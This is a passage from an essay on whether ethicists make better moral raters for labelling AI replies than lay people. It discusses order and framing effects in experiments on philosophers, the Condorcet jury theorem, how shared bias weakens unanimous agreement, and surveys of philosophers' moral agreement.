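Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases in varying order to philosophers, other academics and people without advanced degrees. Cushman and Greene (2011), writing while the study was still in preparation, reported that it included about 280 philosophers. Some cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, killing one person. In the Push version, someone can save the five only by pushing a person into its path. Other pairs contrasted a drunk driver who harms nobody with one who kills someone, and snatching a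 life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer them one's own.

The order in which people read the cases changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. Schwitzgebel (2012) explains that people who read Switch first tend to accept it but still condemn Push, so they rate the two cases differently. People who read Push first condemn it and are then more likely to judge Switch just as harshly. The effect was no smaller overall among philosophers with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics.

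The order of the cases also seemed to influence philosophers' principles. Rini reports that about two-thirds of philosophers accepted the *doctrine of double effect* after seeing the cases in one order, and less than one-third after seeing them in the reverse order. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Non-philosophers' acceptance of it did not depend on the order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested that philosophers may be especially good at adjusting their principles to fit their verdicts, even when those verdicts resulted from the arbitrary order of the cases.

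Rini doubts that the study tested expertise. Ethicists have taught and argued about trolley cases for years, so one would expect them to repeat their usual answers whatever the order of the cases. Some did not, but several possible explanations don't count against their expertise. They may have skimmed the survey, or had no settled opinion until they had to give one. When philosophers build theories, they are supposed to rely on *considered judgments*, which are confident and stable, and discard the rest. Rini also points out that only a minority shifted. On the doctrine of double effect, an estimated 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists did so.

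Rini distinguishes having better intuitions from using them better. Philosophers could have the same flawed first reactions as everyone else but be good at noticing which ones to discard. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, likewise argue that the expertise defence can partly succeed if its defenders distinguish the different practices that make up philosophical work. This defence may work for philosophy, but it works less well for labelling, because a rater with hundreds of replies to score mostly gives first reactions, and a form with no "not sure" option gives an ethicist no way to discard a bad one.

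### Reflection, expertise and wording

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), a follow-up study, gave philosophers a better chance to show their expertise. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 104 of them professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the trolley's path, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order moved the average verdict from slightly good to slightly bad.

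Participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others how many would "die", but both wordings described the same outcomes. A similar case involved a nuclear accident. The table combines the disease and nuclear cases and counts only the case each participant saw first.

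| What changed | Participants | Result in one version | Result in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Philosophers | "Die": 79% chose the gamble | "Saved": 32% |
| Wording | Other academics | "Die": 83% chose the gamble | "Saved": 43% |
| Order of trolley cases | Professors specialising in ethics | Switch second: 56% rated both cases the same | Switch first: 26% |
| Order of trolley cases | All other philosophers | Switch second: 52% rated both cases the same | Switch first: 42% |

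Changing the wording shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and other academics' by 40. Chance could easily explain that 7-point difference, as well as the larger order effect among ethics specialists, of whom there were only 99 in this comparison. But the study had a 95% chance of detecting even a fairly small difference between philosophers and other academics, so its failure to find one suggests that any difference is small.

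Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time on the first trolley case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds, but the effects of order and wording did not shrink. Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases or considered themselves experts on them. About 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and order affected them no less than the others. This finding makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to undecided philosophers alone. It doesn't fully answer Rini, who also wanted researchers to question the same philosophers at two different times.

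The follow-up did not replicate the most damaging finding from 2012, that the order in which philosophers read the cases affected whether they later accepted the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers accepted it at nearly the same rate whether they had read Switch first (59%) or second (62%). The evidence that order distorts their verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it distorts their principles.

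The effect of wording may also have an explanation that doesn't involve poor judgment. Both responses to the disease save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved has no reason to prefer either. If the survey makes them choose anyway, letting the wording decide is odd but harmless. The psychologist David Mandel suggests instead that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option look better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing should know the intended meaning. They add that if Mandel were right, the wording should have had the same effect on the second case people saw, but the choices there moved towards those made under the opposite wording.

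Other professionals share this weakness. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which the wording of the disease case influenced intelligence analysts more than college students. They also mention evidence that philosophers do unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments better than comparison groups. So philosophers may be better at analysing a moral problem without being better at judging it correctly.

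### How large the ethicists' advantage is

The 2015 comparison group consisted of people with graduate degrees, so it provides little evidence about how ethicists compare with crowdworkers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020) compared expert ethicists with lay people and tested a wider range of biases. Every participant read five scenarios and said how much they agreed with a moral claim about each. Each scenario had two versions, one expected to raise agreement and the other to lower it.

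In the Focus scenario, for example, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. A man named Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. After reading about both outcomes, participants said whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed.

Horvath and Wiegmann explain on Daily Nous that the number of biases they found in each group depends on whether the statistical test is one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided test covers only shifts in the predicted direction, so it requires weaker evidence than a two-sided test, which covers shifts in either direction.

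| Scenario | What changed | Bias in ethicists | Bias in lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the question mentions the people saved or the person killed | No | Yes |
| Prospect | Whether the options describe lives saved or deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting | How people mentally group gains and losses | One-sided test only | One-sided test only |
| Decoy | Whether there is an extra, irrelevant option | One-sided test only | One-sided test only |
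| Perspective | Whether the person acting is oneself or someone else | No | No |

On the stricter two-sided test, ethicists showed one bias and lay people showed two. On the one-sided test, the counts were three and four. The researchers had predicted the direction of each effect, which is a fair reason to use a one-sided test. But they checked five scenarios in two groups, and having ten chances of a false positive is a reason to prefer the stricter test.

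Counting the biases each group shows is a poor way to measure the ethicists' advantage, because an effect can be barely significant in one group and just miss significance in the other. Comparing the sizes of the effects directly is better. Wiegmann and Horvath found that ethicists were less biased than lay people in Focus and Prospect, with no significant difference in the other three scenarios. Across all five together, ethicists were somewhat less biased, but the difference was not significant. When Schwitzgebel asked on Daily Nous whether they had corrected for multiple comparisons, Wiegmann said they had not, and that with a correction only the advantage in Prospect would remain significant. The clearest evidence of an advantage therefore comes from a single scenario, in which the ethicists were also biased.

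That scenario is also of the same type as the disease case, where Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no advantage. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the discrepancy came from sampling error or from differences in the materials or participants. Higher education in general, rather than philosophical training, may reduce the bias, which would explain why philosophers did better than lay people but no better than other academics. Bauer's *Survey* (2026) announced in July that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers for a study of their intuitions about thought experiments, which may provide more data.

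Someone has to decide that a feature is irrelevant before calling its influence a bias. A reader of Daily Nous objected that the word "killed" may suggest an intention to kill, so people who respond to it may be responding to something that usually matters morally. Horvath replied that nothing in the shark story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead, so lay people who read it that way have misunderstood the case. Ethicists would then still have an advantage, but in reading carefully. That skill would be useful in a rater, and careful readers with no philosophical training might cost a developer less to hire.

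### Whether a rater's conduct matters

Some people would hesitate to take moral direction from ethicists who behave no better than anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, all from universities in five American states. The professors rated how good or bad various acts were, including eating meat, giving to charity, voting and staying in touch with one's mother, and then described their own behaviour. For some topics the researchers also had direct evidence of behaviour, such as voting records.

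Ethicists had somewhat stricter opinions on some topics, including meat and charity, but they did not behave significantly better than the two comparison groups on any topic. Their conduct matched their stated opinions more closely than the other groups' did on voting, and less closely on charity. Only 58% of the professors contacted took part, and much of the evidence is self-reported. However, earlier studies by the same researchers that did not rely on self-report had similar results. Ethicists voted and answered students' emails about as often as other professors did, and ethics books appeared to go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. When other researchers repeated the survey among professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on most topics, although they reported doing better on vegetarianism.

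Whether this affects the quality of a label depends on why ethicists behave as they do. One possibility Schwitzgebel and Rust describe is that reflection helps people discover moral truths but doesn't motivate them to act accordingly. In that case an ethicist's conduct is no evidence against their labels, just as a doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking. Another is *rationalisation*, in which people adjust their moral opinions to excuse what they already do. This would affect labels directly, so an ethicist who had stopped speaking to their own mother might be too ready to approve of the reply that encourages the daughter to do the same.

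The results for meat and charity count against rationalisation as a general explanation. People who shape their principles to suit their habits should not hold stricter principles than colleagues with similar habits. But this doesn't show that the stricter principles are correct. For a developer, a rater's general virtue seems less important than whether they have a personal stake in the item.

An ethicist's conduct may also affect whether people accept a label. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that lay people associate moral experts with a virtuous character. Users might therefore reject an accurate label because they disapprove of the ethicist who supplied it.

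In the survey, 92% of professors outside philosophy gave the worst possible rating on a nine-point scale to stealing $1,000 from a house where one is a guest, compared with 74% of ethicists and 65% of other philosophers. This is probably because some philosophers reserve the end of the scale for worse crimes, rather than because many of them take such theft lightly. If a developer averaged the scores, theft would look less serious in a dataset labelled by philosophers even if everyone had the same opinion of it.

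### What kind of expertise it could be

The expertise defence also draws support from comparisons with other fields, and Rini asks which of these work in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues that moral philosophy differs from mathematics and chess in two ways. Beginners have no strong immediate opinion about a difficult proof or chess position, whereas people with no training in ethics readily give firm verdicts on hard moral cases. Mathematicians and chess players can also learn whether an intuition was right from whether the proof works or who wins the game, but a philosopher who rejects a theory because it clashes with an intuition usually never learns whether that was a mistake.

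Rini accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that morality is unlike mathematics and chess in these ways, but denies that this rules out expertise. People without training also have confident opinions about how objects move, what is making them ill and whether a defendant is guilty, but physicists, doctors and judges are still experts. As for feedback, Rini argues that scientists justify an observation partly by how well it fits other observations and principles, and that lawyers assess a ruling against precedents and other legal principles. Moral philosophers do something similar when they adjust their principles and verdicts on cases until the two fit together.

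The comparison with medicine and physics seems weak where a developer most needs it, because outsiders can see whether patients recover and predictions come true. Rini acknowledges this kind of check in a footnote but suggests that it may not be fully independent of the theories being tested. Ethicists, however, lack even a partly independent check. Law is a closer comparison, since lawyers assess rulings mainly by how they fit with other law. But lawyers start from an agreed body of statutes and precedents, and courts have the right to settle their disputes. There are no such agreed rules or courts for the daughter's question, unless a company writes rules for such cases and asks raters to apply them.

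Rini's argument is also mainly defensive. Some supporters of the expertise defence think that critics of an established philosophical method must prove it unreliable, and a comparison with physics may be enough to answer a critic who has studied only lay people. A developer choosing raters has no established method to defend, so it would want evidence that ethicists judge better before paying more for them. The experiments on order and wording provide little such evidence.

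### Using consistency tests on raters

These experiments measured groups, and some members of each would have given the same verdict in either version. A developer hiring raters can look for such people by giving each candidate some items twice, several weeks apart, with the order of the replies reversed the second time. A candidate who then prefers a different reply is a poor choice for those items, whether an ethicist or a crowdworker.

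Developers can reduce some of these problems without finding better raters. If half the raters see each reply first, order effects will roughly cancel out in the combined label. Wording effects are harder to remove because a developer usually writes a single set of instructions, which may sway all the raters in the same direction. Writing two versions would at least show how much the wording matters. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how people encounter a choice, or training them with feedback, might reduce bias more effectively than telling them to think carefully. But someone would have to decide which contested ethical label is right before giving raters feedback on it.

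If a rater fails a consistency test and the changed feature really was irrelevant, something other than the item's merits influenced the rating. Passing shows much less, because consistent raters can still disagree about the daughter, and a rater who marked every reply as harmful without reading any would pass every test.

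## When agreement among experts is evidence that they are right

Suppose twenty ethicists who have all passed a consistency test read the reply that encourages the daughter to cut off her mother, and all of them call it harmful. How strongly their agreement supports that label depends on how reliable each ethicist is and on whether they could all have made the same mistake.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

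In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how reliable a majority is when a question has two possible answers and one is correct. His theorem assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be wrong. Under these conditions a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

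Take 11 raters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and adding up the probabilities of six, seven and so on up to eleven correct answers gives:

P(majority right) = Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 11. With 101 such raters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. So 11 crowdworkers could outperform an ethicist who is right 70% of the time, even though the ethicist is more accurate than any one of them. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding raters makes the majority less accurate.

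A larger panel can also do worse if the new members are less reliable (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The majority of three ethicists who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. Adding two crowdworkers who are each right 55% of the time would lower this to about 85%.

The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Some people doubt that moral questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the correct answer can still depend on human attitudes. It could be a standard that a society has constructed, provided the standard existed before the vote. The raters also need to be answering the same question, and they may not be if the instructions are vague.

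### Why raters who never meet can share errors

A developer can stop raters from talking to one another, but their errors will still not be independent if something else influences them all, such as misleading evidence or a shared way of thinking about the problem. All the raters who label the replies to the daughter read the same message, which gives only her side. If a controlling partner has turned her against her mother and she doesn't mention him, a hundred raters working alone may all miss it. A written policy is another shared influence.

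Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe voter independence as "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem that does not assume it. Their approach allows for shared evidence and background that help people on some questions and mislead them on others. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of being right on the 70% of items where the shared evidence and background help, and a 20% chance on the 30% where they mislead. A single rater is then right 62% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority of 11 such raters would be right 80% of the time. Instead, it would be right slightly less than 70% of the time, and no panel, however large, could exceed 70%, because the majority of a large panel gets nearly all the misleading items wrong.

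Larger panels are still better than smaller ones in this example, but almost all the benefit comes from the first few raters. To do better than 70%, the developer would have to change what the raters have in common, for instance by giving them more information about the family.

### When unanimity counts for less

A unanimous panel may not be much safer than the majorities in these calculations, as a simple model shows. Let b be the probability that a common cause, such as a bias from the raters' training, determines everyone's answer regardless of the truth, and assume that it is equally likely to produce either answer. Otherwise, the raters judge independently, and each is right with probability p.

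If the reply really is harmful, all n raters could call it harmful either because the common cause made them do so, which has probability b/2, or because there was no common cause and they all judged correctly, which has probability (1 − b)pⁿ. If the reply is not harmful, the common cause could still make them all call it harmful, again with probability b/2, or they could all have made the same mistake independently, with probability (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing the total for a harmful reply by the total for a harmless one gives the *likelihood ratio*:

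[b/2 + (1 − b)pⁿ] / [b/2 + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is how many times more likely a unanimous verdict of "harmful" is if the reply is harmful than if it isn't. A ratio of 1 means that the verdict is no evidence at all. For raters who are right 70% of the time when they judge independently, the ratios are:

| Unanimous raters | No common cause (b = 0) | b = 0.01 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
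| 3 | 13 | 11 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 69 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4,784 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | About 23 million | 1.2 | 1.01 |

If the developer starts out thinking that the reply is as likely to be harmful as not, five independent raters who all call it harmful should raise its confidence that the reply is harmful to nearly 99%. If there is a 20% chance that the raters share a bias, their agreement should raise it only to about 70%, the same as a single rater with no chance of bias. With that same 20% chance, twenty unanimous raters should leave the developer's confidence close to 50%.

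Unanimous agreement becomes weaker evidence as the panel grows because raters who are right only 70% of the time should disagree fairly often. If twenty of them judged independently, they would all be right on about one item in 1,250. When all twenty agree, a common cause is therefore a much more likely explanation, and in this model an answer produced by the common cause carries no information about the truth. Unanimity among only three raters is unsurprising, so it gives less reason to suspect bias.

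Nobody has measured b for ethicists, and 0.2 is only an illustration. But the table shows that even a 1% chance of shared bias makes twenty unanimous raters weaker evidence than three.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They took error rates from an experiment in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then allowed for a small chance that the police had run the line-up so badly that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. If this happens in one line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The ancient Jewish high court, the Sanhedrin, had a rule that seems to reflect a similar suspicion. A defendant went free if all the judges, who numbered 23 in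 ordinary capital cases, found him guilty.

Unanimity is a warning sign only on questions that should divide people who think for themselves. But nearly everyone would presumably recognise that a reply mocking the daughter is bad. If raters are right 99% of the time on items like that, twenty independent raters would usually all agree, and with b = 0.2 the ratio is about 7.5. Even on the easiest items, shared bias limits how strong the evidence from agreement can be. With b = 0.2 the ratio can't exceed 9, no matter how many raters there are or how accurate they are.

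Some disagreement can strengthen the evidence. Suppose the shared bias, when present, moves each rater with 90% probability instead of always. With p = 0.7 and b = 0.2, a split of 15 to 5 has a ratio of about 45, while a vote of 20 to 0 still has a ratio close to 1. Five dissenters are about as many as we would expect from independent raters of this quality, and far more than we would expect if the bias were present. Developers who filter out disputed items, or press raters to reach consensus, discard this information.

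### Advisers who think alike

The philosopher Adam Elga contrasts two groups of advisers. Members of the first group always agree with one another. Learning that one of them disagrees with you may be a good reason to reconsider, but a second member's disagreement should not move you any further, because you already knew what the second would say. Members of the other group form their opinions separately. You could not have predicted the second adviser's opinion from the first's, so a second disagreement gives you an additional reason to reconsider.

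In Elga's example, advisers who think alike may still be good advisers, but their shared opinion deserves the weight of one good opinion, not twenty. In the line-up example, a biased procedure makes the witnesses' answers worthless. A developer therefore needs to know how much the members of a profession influence one another or respond to the same influences, and whether those influences lead them towards the truth.

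Advisers who agree for the same reason can still have reached their view independently. The abstract of *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* distinguishes agreement that supplies a new reason for a belief from agreement that confirms someone's interpretation of the reasons they already had. If a second ethicist also thinks the reply to the daughter is harmful because one message is too little to go on, the developer gains no new reason, but does learn that the reason seems good to someone else, provided the second ethicist thought it through alone.

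### McGrath's argument and why the numbers matter

How much agreement there is, and how independent it is, also matters to a well-known argument that people lack moral knowledge. In outline, Sarah McGrath's argument is:

1. On hotly contested moral questions, other people disagree with us, and we have no more reason to suspect them of error than to suspect ourselves.
2. If so, our beliefs about those questions are not knowledge.
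3. Therefore our beliefs about those questions are not knowledge.

*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) traces the condition in the first premise to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Not every public controversy meets it. Many people reject evolution, but someone who accepts it can cite the consensus of biologists as a reason to think the other side is wrong. McGrath thinks nobody can do this for contested moral questions, because of the credentials problem and because philosophers have long studied these questions without reaching agreement. She concludes that academics should not regard their own moral beliefs as more credible than those of lay people.

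A related argument relies on *conciliationism*, the view that someone who discovers that an apparent *epistemic peer* disagrees with them should move substantially towards the peer's opinion or suspend judgment. An apparent epistemic peer is someone a person considers as likely as themselves to be right about the question. Sampson points out in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that if conciliationism is true, people would have to suspend judgment on a great many moral questions, including abortion, capital punishment and eating meat, because excellent philosophers disagree about them.

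Both arguments depend on how many people are on each side. Read literally, Sidgwick's condition might allow a single dissenter to deprive everyone else of knowledge, which seems far too strong. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) considers someone who gets one answer to an arithmetic problem when 99 people of equal ability get another. That person should become extremely confident that the 99 are right. By the same reasoning, the 99 have little reason to doubt their answer. Conciliationism gives a developer no reason to favour either answer if ethicists split evenly on whether the reply to the daughter is harmful, but it could strongly favour the majority if they split 95 to 5. Surveys suggest that lopsided splits are common on practical questions. However, a 95 to 5 split supports the majority this strongly only if most of the 95 reached their opinions independently. Elga mentions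 in a footnote that a full account would have to allow for this.

It also matters whose opinions the developer counts. Since McGrath does not treat ethicists as more credible than lay people, a consensus among a few thousand ethicists would not settle a question on which millions of other people are evenly split. A developer who counted only ethicists would be assuming that they are better judges, which is the point in dispute.

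King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, objects that the key premise of the argument has too little support and is probably false. McGrath (2011), in *Reply to King*, defends the argument but, as Sherman describes, concedes that people can sometimes have reason to trust one side more without first knowing the answer. For example, abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgment. They had this reason even without an independent check on whether slavery was wrong, because money is known to distort judgment on other subjects. McGrath doubts that any current controversy is as clear. For a developer, the concession still supports Goldman's suggestion of looking at raters' interests.

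Elga thinks that conciliationism requires less suspension of judgment than it appears to. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, how terminally ill infants should be treated, and what role rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion and has no obligation to move halfway toward Beth's view. This may be a reasonable way for Ann to manage her own beliefs, but as Elga acknowledges, people who do this will tend to count as peers those whose opinions are like their own. If a company chooses its ethicists this way, their agreement with one another and with the company will partly result from how it chose them.

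Sampson objects that conciliationism undermines itself. Excellent philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so by its own standard nobody should be confident that it is true. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that a fully conciliatory view can give incoherent advice and proposes an exception for disagreements about disagreement itself. Sampson replies that the case for this exception depends on further claims that philosophers dispute.

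Developers can largely avoid this debate, because a label can be useful without amounting to knowledge, as long as it is more likely to be correct than the one they would otherwise have used. Even if McGrath's argument is entirely right, the majority view among independent ethicists could still be some evidence about the answer.

### Shared bias and shared insight

Ethicists have several things in common that could lead them to make the same errors. They are not a random selection of people, and may be unusually fond of abstract argument or come disproportionately from families that could afford years of study with uncertain prospects. They also read many of the same books and discuss many of the same cases. If those books contain a lot about individual autonomy and little about what adult children owe their parents, ethicists may all be too ready to approve of the daughter's break. This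 would be *shared professional bias*, an error common to a profession because of who enters it, how they train or what it rewards.

Rewards can produce agreement even when people privately have doubts. The economists Ottaviani and Sørensen have argued that advisers who want to seem clever may agree with what people already believe and withhold contrary information. A young ethicist who hopes for a permanent post might have a similar reason to avoid voicing an opinion that senior colleagues find foolish. Anonymous labelling would remove some of this pressure but would not undo the effects of years of reading and training.

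Shared training can pass on knowledge. Doctors who agree that a patient has appendicitis learned to recognise it from similar textbooks and teachers, and people don't usually treat this as a reason to doubt them. If ethicists agree because they have all learned to spot the same bad arguments, their agreement is good evidence that they are right, even though they did not reach it independently.

The model of unanimous raters can allow for this. Suppose the common cause, when there is one, leads to the right answer 80% of the time instead of half the time. With p = 0.7 and b = 0.2, five unanimous raters then have a likelihood ratio of about 7 instead of 2.3. As the panel grows, the ratio approaches 4, which corresponds to 80% confidence for a developer who started at 50%. Gunn and colleagues report the equivalent result for their own model. A large unanimous panel is about as reliable as the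 training its members share, so the developer needs to know how often that training leads to the right answer. If it leads to the wrong answer more often than the right one, a large unanimous panel is evidence that its verdict is wrong.

Doctors agreed for centuries that bloodletting worked, and studies of patient outcomes eventually helped discredit it. Moral philosophers' views can't be tested this way, so a developer has to look for indirect evidence that they are right.

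### Telling insight from bias

Agreement among people who hold rival moral theories is one kind of evidence that they are right. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, Kantians by whether they respect people as rational agents, and virtue ethicists by what they show about a person's character. If all three groups think that the reply to the daughter is harmful, a flaw in any one theory can't explain their agreement. But they may have begun with the same intuition and each made their theory fit it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected philosophers of doing something like this with the doctrine of double effect. The agreement would be stronger evidence if some of the ethicists had initially liked the reply and changed their minds because of their theory.

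If most ethicists are secular and left-wing, their politics might explain why they agree. That explanation becomes less likely if religious conservatives in the field reach the same verdict. But there may be too few of them for a reliable comparison, and conservatives who choose a mostly left-wing profession may not be typical. Religious background could matter a good deal on the question of family estrangement, since many religions teach people to honour their parents.

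Developers could also learn from when ethicists acquired their opinions. Researchers could survey students before their first ethics course and again ten years later, including those who had left the field. If future ethicists already held the profession's typical opinions before the course, their training does not explain the agreement. If they changed their minds later, they might have responded to good arguments or merely copied their teachers. Comparing students whose teachers disagree would help to separate these possibilities. The students are more likely to have responded to the arguments if they reach the same opinion whatever their teachers believed, and more likely to have copied if they side with their own teachers.

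Finally, a developer could look at how experts respond to arguments they haven't heard before. People with real insight should keep their opinion when the objections are bad and revise it when they are good. Keeping an opinion is weak evidence of insight by itself, because dogmatists do it too. A researcher could avoid deciding which moral arguments are good by using arguments with a plain logical mistake, half supporting the ethicists' usual verdict and half opposing it. Ethicists who noticed the mistake only when they disliked the conclusion would show bias.

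A profession could pass all of these tests and still be wrong if the wider culture shared its error. But passing them would lower a reasonable estimate of b, and the table shows that a lower b can make a small panel's agreement much stronger evidence.

The choice of raters can also reduce the problem. With p = 0.7 and b = 0.2, ten unanimous ethicists have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Suppose the developer instead asks five ethicists and five family therapists. Each profession has the same 20% chance of a shared bias, but the two biases have unrelated causes. If all ten agree, the ratio is 2.3 × 2.3, or about 5.3. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because ethicists and therapists may well have similar schooling and politics. But it suggests that a developer who can pay for ten raters should care more about finding people who are likely to make different mistakes than about finding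 the ten best ethicists.

### When the public shares an error

These calculations also apply to lay people, who share sources of error too, including the culture they grew up in, the news they follow and the interests of their groups. Crowdworkers may also share a tight deadline and a reluctance to give answers that could get their work rejected. Hiring more crowdworkers would not remove these influences, and even a representative sample does not protect against an error that the whole population shares.

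Slavery is the most familiar example. The philosopher David Killoren, whose argument Sherman discusses, suggests that most of the capable moral judges in history have probably found slavery acceptable. Sherman is less sure, partly because the surviving records mostly express the opinions of powerful people, who were the most likely to benefit from slavery. Leaving out enslaved people would make a majority look larger than it was and remove the people least likely to share the others' bias. For the question about the mother, a panel of only parents might have a similar defect.

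Sherman also describes an odd result of treating everyone's moral judgment as equally reliable. He tentatively thought that there was nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but in a 2014 Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans said it was wrong. If he had to count each of them as a peer, he would have to abandon his tentative view and become highly confident that cloning was wrong. That confidence would be justified if millions of people had examined the question independently, but not if most of them had reacted in the same way to a few alarming films.

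The tests for experts also work for lay majorities, with small changes. A developer could check whether people of different religions, political parties and countries agree, and whether they keep their opinion after learning relevant facts or hearing a good case for the other side. It could also compare people who stand to gain from an answer with people who don't. Experts and the public should face the same standard. It would be unfair to dismiss ethicists' agreement as a product of their education while accepting popular agreement at face value. It would also be unfair to assume that education removes bias, because educated groups may have biases that nobody has identified, as David Estlund has argued.

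Discussing a question before judging it can improve each person's judgment by spreading information that only some of them had, but it also gives everyone more influences in common. In an experiment described in Fortune (2015), residents of two Colorado towns discussed global warming, same-sex civil unions and affirmative action. People in left-leaning Boulder moved further left, and people in conservative Colorado Springs moved further right. The two groups can't both have moved closer to the truth on the same question, so at least one of them became more wrong as its members came to agree more. A developer who wants raters to discuss difficult items should therefore record what each of them thinks beforehand.

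## What ethicists and bioethicists agree on, and where the public differs

The philosopher Boespflug used two surveys to test moral philosophers' reputation for agreeing on nothing, and found large majorities on most practical questions. If they rarely agreed, developers would seldom have to ask how much weight to give their agreement.

### What philosophers agree on

Boespflug recruited respondents for the first survey through two popular philosophy websites and counted the answers of the 364 with a doctorate or master's degree in philosophy. About nine in ten of them claimed some area of ethics as a specialisation or competence. People who respond to a notice on a website may differ from those who ignore it, so for the second survey Boespflug invited 136 ethicists from a random selection of American universities and colleges. Only 48 took part, but the main results were much the same.

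In the first survey, 91% thought abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester, 82.5% in the second and 51% in the third. Among philosophers who specialise in punishment, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. In the second survey, 98% held that governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone condemned slavery. Of roughly 100 issues, only a small minority divided philosophers about evenly. These included zoos, bringing back extinct species, cutting police budgets, and hiring preferences based on race or gender.

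By contrast, when Boespflug asked which general theory of right and wrong is best, the answers in the first survey were almost evenly divided. Philosophers also split over what justifies punishment, though most opposed the death penalty. So people who disagree about what makes an act wrong often agree that it is wrong. This helps developers, because a label records only whether the act is judged wrong.

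The agreement is probably slightly weaker than the percentages suggest, because most of them include only people who took a side. On some questions, such as whether a doctor may help a patient to die, philosophers could also answer "it depends" or say they were unsure. Suppose that 60 out of 100 philosophers call something permissible, 15 call it impermissible and 25 say it depends. Among those who took a side, 80% call it permissible, but only 60% of the whole group do. Leaving out people with no opinion is reasonable, but "it depends" is an opinion, and it may be the best answer to the question about cutting off one's mother.

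Specialists also agreed with each other slightly less than other philosophers did about assisted dying. Among those with a specialisation or competence in the subject who took a side, 78% thought it morally permissible for a doctor to help a patient die. This difference does not support the idea that further study leads philosophers to agree.

Boespflug mainly argues against the claim that ethicists lack moral knowledge because they disagree so much. The surveys do seem to show that this premise is false on most practical questions, at least for disagreement within the profession. But the respondents had something obvious in common, which could make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

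### Whether shared politics explains the agreement

In both surveys, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, and self-described "very liberal" respondents outnumbered "very conservative" ones by about 25 to one. Perhaps the philosophers formed their views from their politics and found the arguments afterwards. Boespflug takes this worry seriously and offers four replies.

Boespflug argues that an extra opinion from a competent person deserves some weight even if it is not very independent. That is true, but the weight can be tiny when a group shares a bias. Boespflug also finds it suspicious that ethicists are accused of groupthink only now, after writers on moral disagreement had always assumed that ethicists think nothing alike. But those writers were guessing, and Boespflug's own surveys suggest that they were wrong, so someone who now suspects groupthink may be responding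 to new data rather than making an excuse.

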